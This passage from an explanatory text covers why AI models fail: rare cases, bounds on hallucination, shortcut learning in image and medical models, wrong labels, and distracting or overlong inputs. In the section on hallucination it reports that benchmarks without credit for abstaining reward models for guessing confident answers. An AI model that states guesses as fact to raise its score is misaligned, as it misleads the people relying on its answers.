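Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 80 of the frauds but wrongly flags 200 honest payments. Its recall is 80%, and its precision is 80 out of 280, or 29%. It makes 220 mistakes (20 missed frauds and 200 false alarms), so its accuracy is 97.8%, which is lower than that of the program that never flags anything. The bank would still much rather have the detector. The detector could flag more payments to raise recall, but its precision would fall, and the right balance depends on whether a missed fraud costs the bank more than an annoyed customer.

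When a disease is rare, even an accurate model can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, a model that recognises 99% of patients and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people will find 99 of the 100 patients in a population of a million, but it will also raise 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is therefore just under 1%. A hospital may still find the model useful for choosing whom to examine further, but a doctor who treated every alarm as a diagnosis would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

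Getting a model that good would be difficult anyway. To find 1,000 patients by scanning people at random, researchers would need about 10 million scans. If the share of missed patients fell as a power law with exponent $b = 0.3$, halving it would take ten times as many patients, which for some diseases is more than there are in the country. Patients would also be scarce in testing, since a random sample of 10,000 people would contain about one.

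### The long tail

Rare cases are a bigger problem when there are many kinds of them, because together they can be common. These kinds are called the *long tail*. If 10,000 kinds of case each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, together they make up 10% of all cases. A training set of 100,000 examples will contain no examples of about 37% of those kinds, and a set twice that size will still miss about 14%.

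When a giraffe without spots was born in Tennessee, the first since the 1970s, Shane showed its photograph to Google's chatbot Bard. Bard mentioned spots that weren't there several times and described how they were distributed. Nearly every giraffe in its training data would have had spots, so a description that included them was the probable answer.

The long tail may also help explain why learning curves are so shallow. Consider the crudest possible learner, which remembers every case it has seen and fails on every other. If case $i$ has probability $p_i$, the learner gets it wrong when that case comes up next and none of the $n$ training examples was of that kind. Its expected error is therefore

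$$\text{error}(n) = \sum_i p_i\,(1 - p_i)^n.$$

If the frequency of the $i$th most common case is proportional to $i^{-1.43}$, this sum shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.3}$, about the rate that Hestness and colleagues measured for images and speech. Most of each new batch repeats common cases, from which this learner gains nothing. Real models generalise, unlike this learner, so the match doesn't prove that the tail of rare cases caused the measured curves. But standard theory for simple models predicts exponents of ½ or 1, which are much too steep, and Hutter (2021) showed in *Learning Curve Theory* that even a toy model can produce a power law with any exponent.

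Researchers can study the tail directly in language models by counting how often a fact appears in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the text used for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of general text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion internal numbers, or parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

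Questions about obscure things do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many documents. It barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model was already getting them wrong. This is good evidence that the documents made the difference, although the count was rough. In a hand check, only about 60% of the documents contained any useful information.

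Adding another large collection of web text wouldn't have helped much. The order of facts from most to least common was similar across five collections gathered separately by different groups (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others. Performance improved with model size, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives a lower figure of $10^{15}$, which is still over 5,000 times BLOOM's size.

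Results from newer models suggest that this was too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between storing a fact and being able to answer questions about it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model also correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which were reversed. A model might say where Oasis played its first show but fail to name the band that played its first show at that club.

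The leading models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. A fact's rarity mainly affected whether the models could answer, more than whether they had stored it. The table gives the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how common a page's facts are.

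| Gemini 3 Pro | Most visited fifth of pages | Least visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it could answer on directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| The same, after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

A model that has seen too few examples of a fact may therefore lack it altogether if the model is small or old, while a large model has often learned the fact but has trouble recalling it. Letting the model write out some reasoning before it answers recovers many of these facts. Calderon and colleagues point out that Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts. Many others are far more obscure than those on even its little-visited pages, such as facts about people and places that one local newspaper mentioned once.

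### Facts seen only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate from facts of this sort. The argument applies to *base models*, language models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants, and to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing one answer doesn't help with the next. Plausible but false answers to questions about such facts are a common kind of *hallucination*.

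Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about eight famous people, ten statements each, and the other 20 are about 20 people who appear once each. The *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, is 20%.

If we pick one of the 100 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, meaning that none of the other 99 mention the same person. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of how often the *next* birthday from the same source will belong to someone who isn't in the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For such a person, nothing in the training text favours any of the 365 dates. If the model always names a date, it will be wrong on about $0.2 \times 364/365 \approx 20\%$ of birthday questions, even if it has perfectly memorised the birthdays of all 28 people in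 its training text, including the singletons.

The formal result says that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With only 100 training examples, the third term is over 6, so the bound is negative and tells us nothing about the error rate. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the bound is $0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta$, so the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus $\delta$.

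$\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to a set of answers and those answers' total share of the real text. The set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability above a small threshold, here 1 in 364. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if the two totals differed, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the text better.

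The result rests on several assumptions:

- The right answers are random and unrelated to each other.
- Each fact can be written in only one way.
- The training text contains no false statements.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when any of the last three assumptions fails, as all three do in practice. But if the first assumption fails and the answers do follow a pattern, the minimum error rate can be lower. For example, a model may guess a stranger's native language from a surname, so the same minimum doesn't apply to every kind of fact.

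The conclusion depends heavily on abstention, or answering "I don't know". In the formal set-up, the training text contains either the right answer or "I don't know", which never counts as an error. If 100 "I don't know" answers were added to the 100 birthday statements, the singleton rate would be 20 out of 200, or 10%, and the floor would fall by half. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would be a very poor imitation of text in which people do state birthdays, so $\delta$ would be large and the bound would not imply any minimum error rate.

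The theorem shows that a base model cannot both match its training text well and avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that this doesn't mean every language model must hallucinate. They give the example of a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist after pretraining largely because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for abstaining. On such a test, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has no chance.

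*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already proved a similar bound without questions or abstention. It noted that any model that gives every sentence some probability will eventually produce a false one, so the useful question is how often. *Innovation* (2026) also distinguishes whether hallucination must occur from how often it does, and points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative when the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements.

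Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that choose each item in a record based on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, listing actors, title, director, genre and year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the false share to be only half the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too. The direction of the effect is clear, but models this simple also make false records by joining pieces of true ones, which a large language model is better able to avoid.

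Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned language models on short biographies. They found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%, with significant reductions in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates, partly to discourage memorisation, but models need to memorise arbitrary facts. Making them somewhat overconfident about the facts they have learned well also leaves less probability for invented ones.

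### What pretraining changed

For many tasks, pretraining has cut the number of examples a developer must supply from thousands to a handful. Kandpal and colleagues showed each model four sample questions with their answers before asking the real one, and found similar trends with other numbers of samples. Four examples can be enough because the model has already learned English and how to answer questions from its pretraining text, so the examples only have to indicate which of its skills to use. Shane's network, by contrast, had to use the same 200 jokes to learn both which letters tend to follow others and how to be funny.

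Those four samples didn't supply missing facts, though. BLOOM's accuracy still depended on how many documents had mentioned the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues gave another family of models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy on the rarest questions rose dramatically, so these models could do the task but had lacked the information. Similarly, if a firm wants a model to sort its orders, a few examples may teach the model the format of a product code, but no number of examples will teach it what an unlisted code stands for.

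Languages with little written text suffer from both kinds of shortage, though not equally. Every sentence contains some grammar, so even a modest collection of text repeats the main patterns many times, and a model trained on many languages can apply what it learns from related ones. As a rough guide, if the 2017 curve for predicting words held for a language with a thousandth as much text as English, a model trained on that language alone would have a loss about 1.6 times as high, making it much worse but not useless.

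A model's knowledge of facts is more vulnerable to thin data. A fact mentioned in 10,000 English documents may appear in only 10 in a smaller language. If a model could use only text in the language of the question, a gap of that size would correspond to BLOOM's fall in accuracy from over 55% to 25%. Models can carry some facts across languages, which should reduce the drop, but Kandpal and colleagues tested only English and didn't measure by how much. Models can't carry over facts that nobody has written down in a larger language, such as the name of a village's headteacher or the local word for a crop disease.

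## How does training data teach a system the wrong lesson?

A model can learn the wrong rule even from plenty of varied examples, because some feature of the examples may accompany the right answer without being part of it. A *shortcut* is a rule that uses such a feature and works on the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

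At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. A person would choose shape, but the pictures give no reason to prefer it. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, so it adds to $C - B$, as defined earlier, and not to $B - A$.

### The grass rule

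Suppose half the photographs in a collection contain sheep. Let $a$ be the share of sheep photographs that show grass, and $b$ the share of the others that do. The rule "grass means sheep" is right on $a$ of the first group and $1 - b$ of the second, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b).$$

A rule that labels every photograph showing grass as a sheep photograph is 95% accurate if grass appears in 95% of the sheep photographs and 5% of the others. This holds both in training and on a held-out test from the same collection. If grass appears in half of each group, the rule is 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. A model that ignores grass and recognises the animals correctly 90% of the time would be far more useful, but it would score lower than the grass rule on the held-out test.

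A model that can recognise sheep may still give more weight to grass. Suppose it uses both clues, their errors are independent, and the animal clue is right for 90% of photographs with sheep and 90% of those without. In an empty field, the animal clue correctly indicates "no sheep", a result nine times as common in photographs without sheep. But grass is 19 times as common in photographs with sheep. The odds are therefore 19 to 9 in favour of sheep, a probability of 68%. The model would wrongly answer "sheep", even though that is the best possible answer given the training collection.

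| Accuracy of the animal clue | Probability of "sheep" in an empty field |
|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

In this case, recognizing the animal better fixes the error without changing the data. Shortcuts are most dangerous when the right feature is hard to detect and the wrong one is easy, as often happens in medical images.

### Why training settles on the easier feature

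In the table, the model has already learned to recognise the animal, but training can also prevent it from learning this. Image models commonly train on the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Each example pushes the model's score for that answer up with a force of $1 - p$. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5, so every photograph pushes the model with a force of about 0.5 to rely on any feature that goes with the right answer.

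Greenness takes very little processing to detect, while the outline of a sheep takes a lot, so the model learns grass first. Say it now gives 95% probability to whatever answer the grass indicates. The photographs that fit the grass rule push with a force of only 0.05, and the exceptions with 0.95. The average push toward recognising the animal is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

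less than a fifth of what it was. Half of it comes from the exceptions, and in a collection of 1,000 photographs there are only 50 of those. A flexible network can memorise 50 photographs without learning what a sheep looks like. The stars and moons had no exceptions at all, so the push toward shape kept shrinking as the network grew more confident about position.

Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that the usual loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor, and that the usual training procedures favour simple functions. What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. For example, a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same filters all over a picture. Geirhos and colleagues add that how these factors interact is poorly understood outside simple cases, so the calculation above explains the tendency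 but can't predict which shortcut a large network will learn.

### Sheep and fish

The best-known example of the grass rule comes from Shane's 2018 post on AI Weirdness, in which Microsoft's captioning service reported sheep in empty fields. The service also mislabeled real sheep in unusual settings, calling them cats indoors and dogs when they were on leashes. Shane gave no counts, and many of the related examples she collected on Twitter came from a different program.

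Shane's later experiment is stronger evidence. In the talk published by G-Research, she described taking a photograph that the service had captioned correctly and erasing every sheep with Photoshop. The caption and tags stayed the same. Since she had changed only the sheep, the landscape was enough to produce the word "sheep", at least for that picture. She could only guess why, because she had no access to the training data.

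The case of the tench, a large freshwater fish, comes from researchers who could inspect how their model classified photographs. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a network that cuts a photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each patch separately for every kind of object, and averages the scores. BagNet was surprisingly accurate, and with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its five best guesses included the right answer for 87.6% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection.

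The averaging lets us see exactly how much each patch contributed. When Brendel and Bethge listed the patches with the highest scores for "tench", many showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to pose with a tench as a trophy, so hands are a very good clue in these photographs.

This is direct evidence about BagNet, whose patches are too small to contain a whole fish, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks. Hiding the parts of an image that mattered to BagNet also hurt the performance of several ordinary networks, but the more accurate ones were less affected, and the study didn't test whether the fish was still recognisable with the fingers erased. BagNet also didn't always depend on surroundings. When it classified a deer, it made almost no use of the forest in the background.

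### Rulers beside skin tumours

Roberto Novoa, one of the Stanford researchers who trained a model to recognise skin cancer, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the algorithm was "more likely to call it cancer" if the image contained a ruler, because images with rulers in their dataset were more often malignant. He gave no figures. Two other accounts go further: Shane's book says the team found it had built a "ruler detector", and Physics World reports that the network was actually looking for a ruler. The ruler's influence is a real fault, but it doesn't make the model a ruler detector, and the same model had roughly matched 21 dermatologists.

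Later experiments tested this sort of fault under controlled conditions. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues gave a commercial network photographs of 130 skin lesions, each with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) used the same photographs and lists 107 harmless lesions and 23 cancers. The ink raised the share of harmless lesions that the network called malignant by about 40 percentage points. Winkler's group then digitally added rulers to the images in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that they found a similar level of bias. Because each lesion was compared with itself, the ink and the rulers must have caused the change.

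However, the effect depends on the dataset. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had no access to the commercial network's training data. To get a similar bias from public images, they had to remove the harmless lesions with ink marks and duplicate the malignant lesions with ink marks. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) even cites earlier work in which rulers tended to accompany harmless lesions. In that 2023 study, inserting black frames into test images switched almost every diagnosis from benign to malignant, while inserting rulers had less effect. The frames were about five times as common in one class as in the other, and the rulers only 1.4 times, so the more unevenly distributed object had the larger effect, as the grass calculation would predict.

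Networks can also learn from cues that are harder to see than rulers and frames. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) removed the colours inside the lesion, then its border, then its size, and trained networks on what was left. The networks still classified the images much better than chance. Something in the remaining skin or the way the photographs were taken must have indicated the diagnosis, but the researchers could not identify it.

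### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

The best evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly.

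The researchers measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. About 92% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that looks only at the hospital has an AUC of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.92 - 0.20) = 0.86,$$

by the same formula as the grass rule. The trained network reached 0.93 on held-out images from the two hospital systems but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

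A drop like this could have other causes, such as different patients, so the researchers rebuilt the training set to give both hospital systems the same rate of pneumonia. Performance then held up in Indiana. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one system, the score rose on held-out images from the original systems but not on images from Indiana. Changing only the link between hospital and disease had produced the false improvement.

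The classifier had learned a fair amount about pneumonia, though less than its developers would have believed. It achieved an AUC of 0.82 on the Indiana images, which all came from one hospital system, so knowing the source could not help it there. Geirhos and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that it got its results "without learning much about pneumonia at all", helped by clues such as a metal token that technicians place on the scan.

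*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a more extreme version. Developers in a hurry had often taken images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of other people from another, so an image's source alone revealed the diagnosis. Models trained this way scored almost perfectly on held-out images but much worse at new hospitals. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers used a second network to alter images until the diagnosis changed. It altered text markers at the edges and the position of the shoulders, among other things.

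Other medical images contain similar clues. Medical Xpress (2021) describes models that identified the hospital from the way it stained slides of tumour tissue, then used this to predict how patients would fare. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital network in New Hampshire, had a model predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate beans, a deliberately absurd task. Ocean State Media reports that the predictions were often right because the model could infer a person's race and sex, the city and the type of scanner. If the task had been plausible, such as predicting heart disease, the researchers might have mistaken the model's success for evidence of a link between knees and the disease.

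### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

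Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a model trained on hospital records can learn the opposite. Doctors explained that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Suppose an asthmatic's risk of dying is 15% at home and 5% in intensive care, and the average patient's risk is 11%. The model learns from the 5% death rate in the records and ranks asthmatics among the safest patients. If a hospital follows the model's advice and sends them home, their risk rises to 15%.

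The rule came from the other program, although people often tell this as a story about a neural network that would have killed patients. The team never used the neural network on patients, partly because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a new, readable model to the records, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, so the pattern in the data is well supported. The explanation for the pattern rests on the doctors' knowledge of how they treated people.

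Unlike the grass rule, the asthma rule would pass a test at a new hospital that treated asthmatics the same way. Its predictions are accurate as long as nobody acts on them. The failure that occurs when people do act on them counts toward $D - C$, as defined earlier, and scoring more patients under their usual treatment would not reveal it.

### Wrong labels

In all of these cases the labels were correct. Labels can also be wrong, and how much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are random. If labellers accidentally swap 6% of "sheep" and "no sheep" labels, most photographs of any kind still have the right label, so with enough data a model can learn the right rule. The test becomes misleading, though. A model with a true error rate of 5% gets marked wrong on

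$$0.05 \times 0.94 + 0.95 \times 0.06 = 10.4\%$$

of the photographs. If the labellers instead call every young goat a sheep, then more examples teach the mistake more thoroughly, and a test with the same labels rewards it.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. Software flagged doubtful labels, and paid workers checked them and found that about half were wrong. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. The figure was at least 6% for ImageNet and about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. The true rates could be higher, because the workers checked only flagged labels.

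On the mislabelled images, larger networks tended to agree more with the original wrong labels, and smaller ones did better on the corrected labels. The larger networks had apparently learned some of the labellers' regular mistakes. A developer who chose between models by their scores on the uncorrected labels could therefore pick the worse one.

### Irrelevant training material

Some training data is correct but useless. Besides misplacing legs, Nvidia's cat generator drew blocks of meaningless lettering because its training pictures included internet memes. Shane said in her talk that the program treated the lettering as part of a cat. Adjustments that improved the lettering did nothing to fix the legs.

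Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this sort of harm in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They trained language models on biographies of invented people, mixed with junk that made up seven-eighths of the text. The junk consisted of other biographies that each appeared too rarely to learn. When each useful biography appeared 100 times in training, the junk could cut the amount the models stored from the useful biographies by a factor of 20. The loss was much smaller with many more repetitions, so the junk seems to have wasted training time more than it permanently filled the models' memory. Marking the useful text with the name of its source also recovered much of the loss, because the models could then learn which text was worth storing.

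Irrelevant material does not always hurt. Allen-Zhu and Li designed their junk data to be useless, but real text rarely is. A language model trained only on text about cooking would be worse at following a recipe than one also trained on text about chemistry and shopping.

### Does scale help?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that making a dataset far larger does not remove its shortcuts. If 95% of sheep stand on grass in a thousand photographs, roughly 95% will in a million from the same source. They also noted that BERT, an early language model with extensive pretraining, could beat chance at choosing between arguments by using cues such as the word "not". When researchers removed such cues, its performance fell to chance.

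For ordinary photographs, this now looks too pessimistic. One test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Older networks chose the shape only 20–30% of the time, while people chose it about 96% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for its very large model. That model also had a different design and far more training images, so we can't attribute the whole gain to size. But as in the table of empty fields, a model relies less on the wrong feature when it is better at detecting the right one.

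*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models learn a subtler shortcut, linking a question's grammatical pattern to its topic. A model can therefore answer a nonsense question with a place name because the question has the grammar of a geography question. The effect appeared in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick as well as in small models.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models, including GPT-5, still often answered correctly. A doctor may also be able to answer some of these questions from the text alone, but then a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can read a scan. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the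 other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, and by 38 for Llama 3.3. The new format may be harder, which would explain some of the drop but not why the models differed so much.

These tests predate the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. There is less reason to expect improvement in specialised medical models, because they learn from smaller collections that still contain misleading clues. *CAMEO* (2026) still lists rulers and the colour of the surrounding skin among the recurring shortcuts in skin-image datasets. A bigger network may identify tumours more accurately, but it will also get better at recognising which scanner produced an image. If every cancer image in the collection came from one scanner, increasing the network's size will not enable it to determine whether the developer wanted it to detect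 the cancer or the scanner.

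## Which inputs confuse a system that was trained well?

A model can learn the right rule from good data and still get a case wrong because of something in the input. Imagine an assistant that pays a firm's invoices correctly when they are short, clear and genuine. Seven kinds of input could still make it fail:

- Irrelevant: the invoice also lists last year's prices, and the assistant pays one of those.
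- Overlong: the amount due is on page 180 of a 200-page file.
- Out of date: a clerk already paid this invoice last month.
- Ambiguous: the firm has two suppliers called Smith.
- False premise: the covering email asks for the discount in a contract that has no discount.
- Degraded: the scan is too blurred to tell a 3 from an 8.
- Deceptive: a fraudster wrote the invoice.

The errors in this section come from a fault in a single input, and the assistant would usually get the case right if someone removed the confusing part or supplied a clean copy. Held-out tests often contain only tidy inputs, so these errors tend to appear in $C - B$, defined earlier. Shortcuts differ in that they come from the training data and affect every case that has the misleading feature.

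### Irrelevant details

In a well-known school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for \$2 each, so she makes

$$(16 - 3 - 4) \times 2 = \$18.$$

If the problem also includes the sentence "Five of the eggs she sells are slightly smaller than the others," she still makes \$18, because every egg costs \$2 whatever its size. A model that also subtracts the five small eggs gets \$8. In that case, the added sentence is a *distractor*, irrelevant material that changes the system's answer.

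*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that language models do worse on problems when irrelevant information is added. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test in *GSM-Symbolic* and found that one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were matching patterns and not really reasoning.

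That conclusion also relied on a separate finding that models did worse when only the names and numbers in a problem changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that experiment on 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also had larger numbers, which explained some of the remaining change. The researchers didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, so their results don't alter the 65% figure, but that figure describes the worst-affected model of 2024.

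In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked inside the model Llama 3.3 to find where the irrelevant clause causes the error. They paired each problem the model got wrong with a version it got right, in which the added clause used the same number in a harmless description. They then copied the model's internal state for the harmless version into its run on the distracting one. Copying at an early layer fixed the answer, but by layer 36 of 80 it had almost no effect. Other experiments showed that the model selects which operations to perform at around this layer, before it fills in the numbers. In Janet's case, the model would read the problem correctly, plan one subtraction too many, and then do the arithmetic correctly.

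Qu and Gomes also identified 134 small components that reduced the model's tendency to use the irrelevant clause. Doubling their output corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of components chosen at random. So the model had some ability to ignore the clause, but it was too weak.

### Do the newest reasoning models still fail?

They do, though how often depends greatly on the distractor. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles made of rules such as "every student who has passed the exam and taken the course can graduate". The model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine. Adding 20 rules that had no bearing on the conclusion gave these results, each on 576 puzzles:

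| Model | Accuracy, no irrelevant rules | Accuracy, 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 76.7% | 50.3% |

Gemini's loss is only five puzzles, which could easily be chance. Reasoning helped both models that the researchers tested with and without it, but the losses of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B show that it doesn't reliably prevent errors. Small open models also vary. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), at least three still solved every puzzle with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with only 64 such rules.

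Results were much worse on economics problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. The passage typically added 37 words to a 226-word problem. Average accuracy fell from 58.7% to 46.4%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the 17 models that reason by default and by 13.9 for the five with no reasoning mode, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

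Akimitsu's conclusion that reasoning gives no protection is too strong. Akimitsu compares different models, each in its default mode, whereas *QMFOL* found a large benefit from switching reasoning on in the same model. The models that reason by default also lost a smaller share of the answers they had been getting right (17%, compared with 31%). But the kind of distractor probably matters more. A model can check a logical rule and discard it, while a plausible paragraph about a market can change which economic model seems to apply.

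The wrong answers were hard to spot, because the final answer still followed from the written reasoning about 85% of the time with the passage added, almost as often as without it. Accuracy also fell most on the problems that a model had rated easiest, which a busy person would be least likely to check. It fell by 17.6 points on those problems, compared with 6.1 on the ones rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because models already failed many of the hardest problems without the passage, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

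Real requests often arrive with other material attached, such as search results or an earlier conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such material to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 on the clean versions, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat history, and 48.0 with a distractor written to resemble the question. These averages give extra weight to the worst scores, but an ordinary average also falls, from 80 to 57. The tailored distractors lowered Gemini's score by under 5 points on competition mathematics but by 51 on one test of combining facts from several documents.

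Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a search function and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones. An agent that mistakes a distractor for evidence may search for more material about it, which adds more distractors to its input.

Extra material does not always lower a model's score. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions that contained unnecessary steps. The scores of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall, while the older GPT-4o mini lost 4 points. Unnecessary steps that are correct don't require a model to change its approach.

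### Long inputs

Extra material also makes an input longer, and *QMFOL* includes a small test that separates the effect of length from that of content. Adding twenty irrelevant rules, or about 600 tokens (the pieces of words in which models read text), lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 points, while adding 600 tokens of filler marked as unimportant lowered it by one point. At this length, the content of the extra text matters far more than its length.

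Models answer less accurately when a text is much longer, even if nothing in it is designed to mislead. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) put one useful sentence into a long text and asked a question that shared hardly any words with it. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with Dresden rather than search for matching words. GPT-4o was right 99.3% of the time with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, about 24,000 words. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy.

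GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better at that length. Developers advertise how many tokens a model can take in, often a million, but that number isn't evidence of how well the model uses them. A model could accept a 200-page file without an error message and still miss the amount on page 180.

### Old requests and other people's requests

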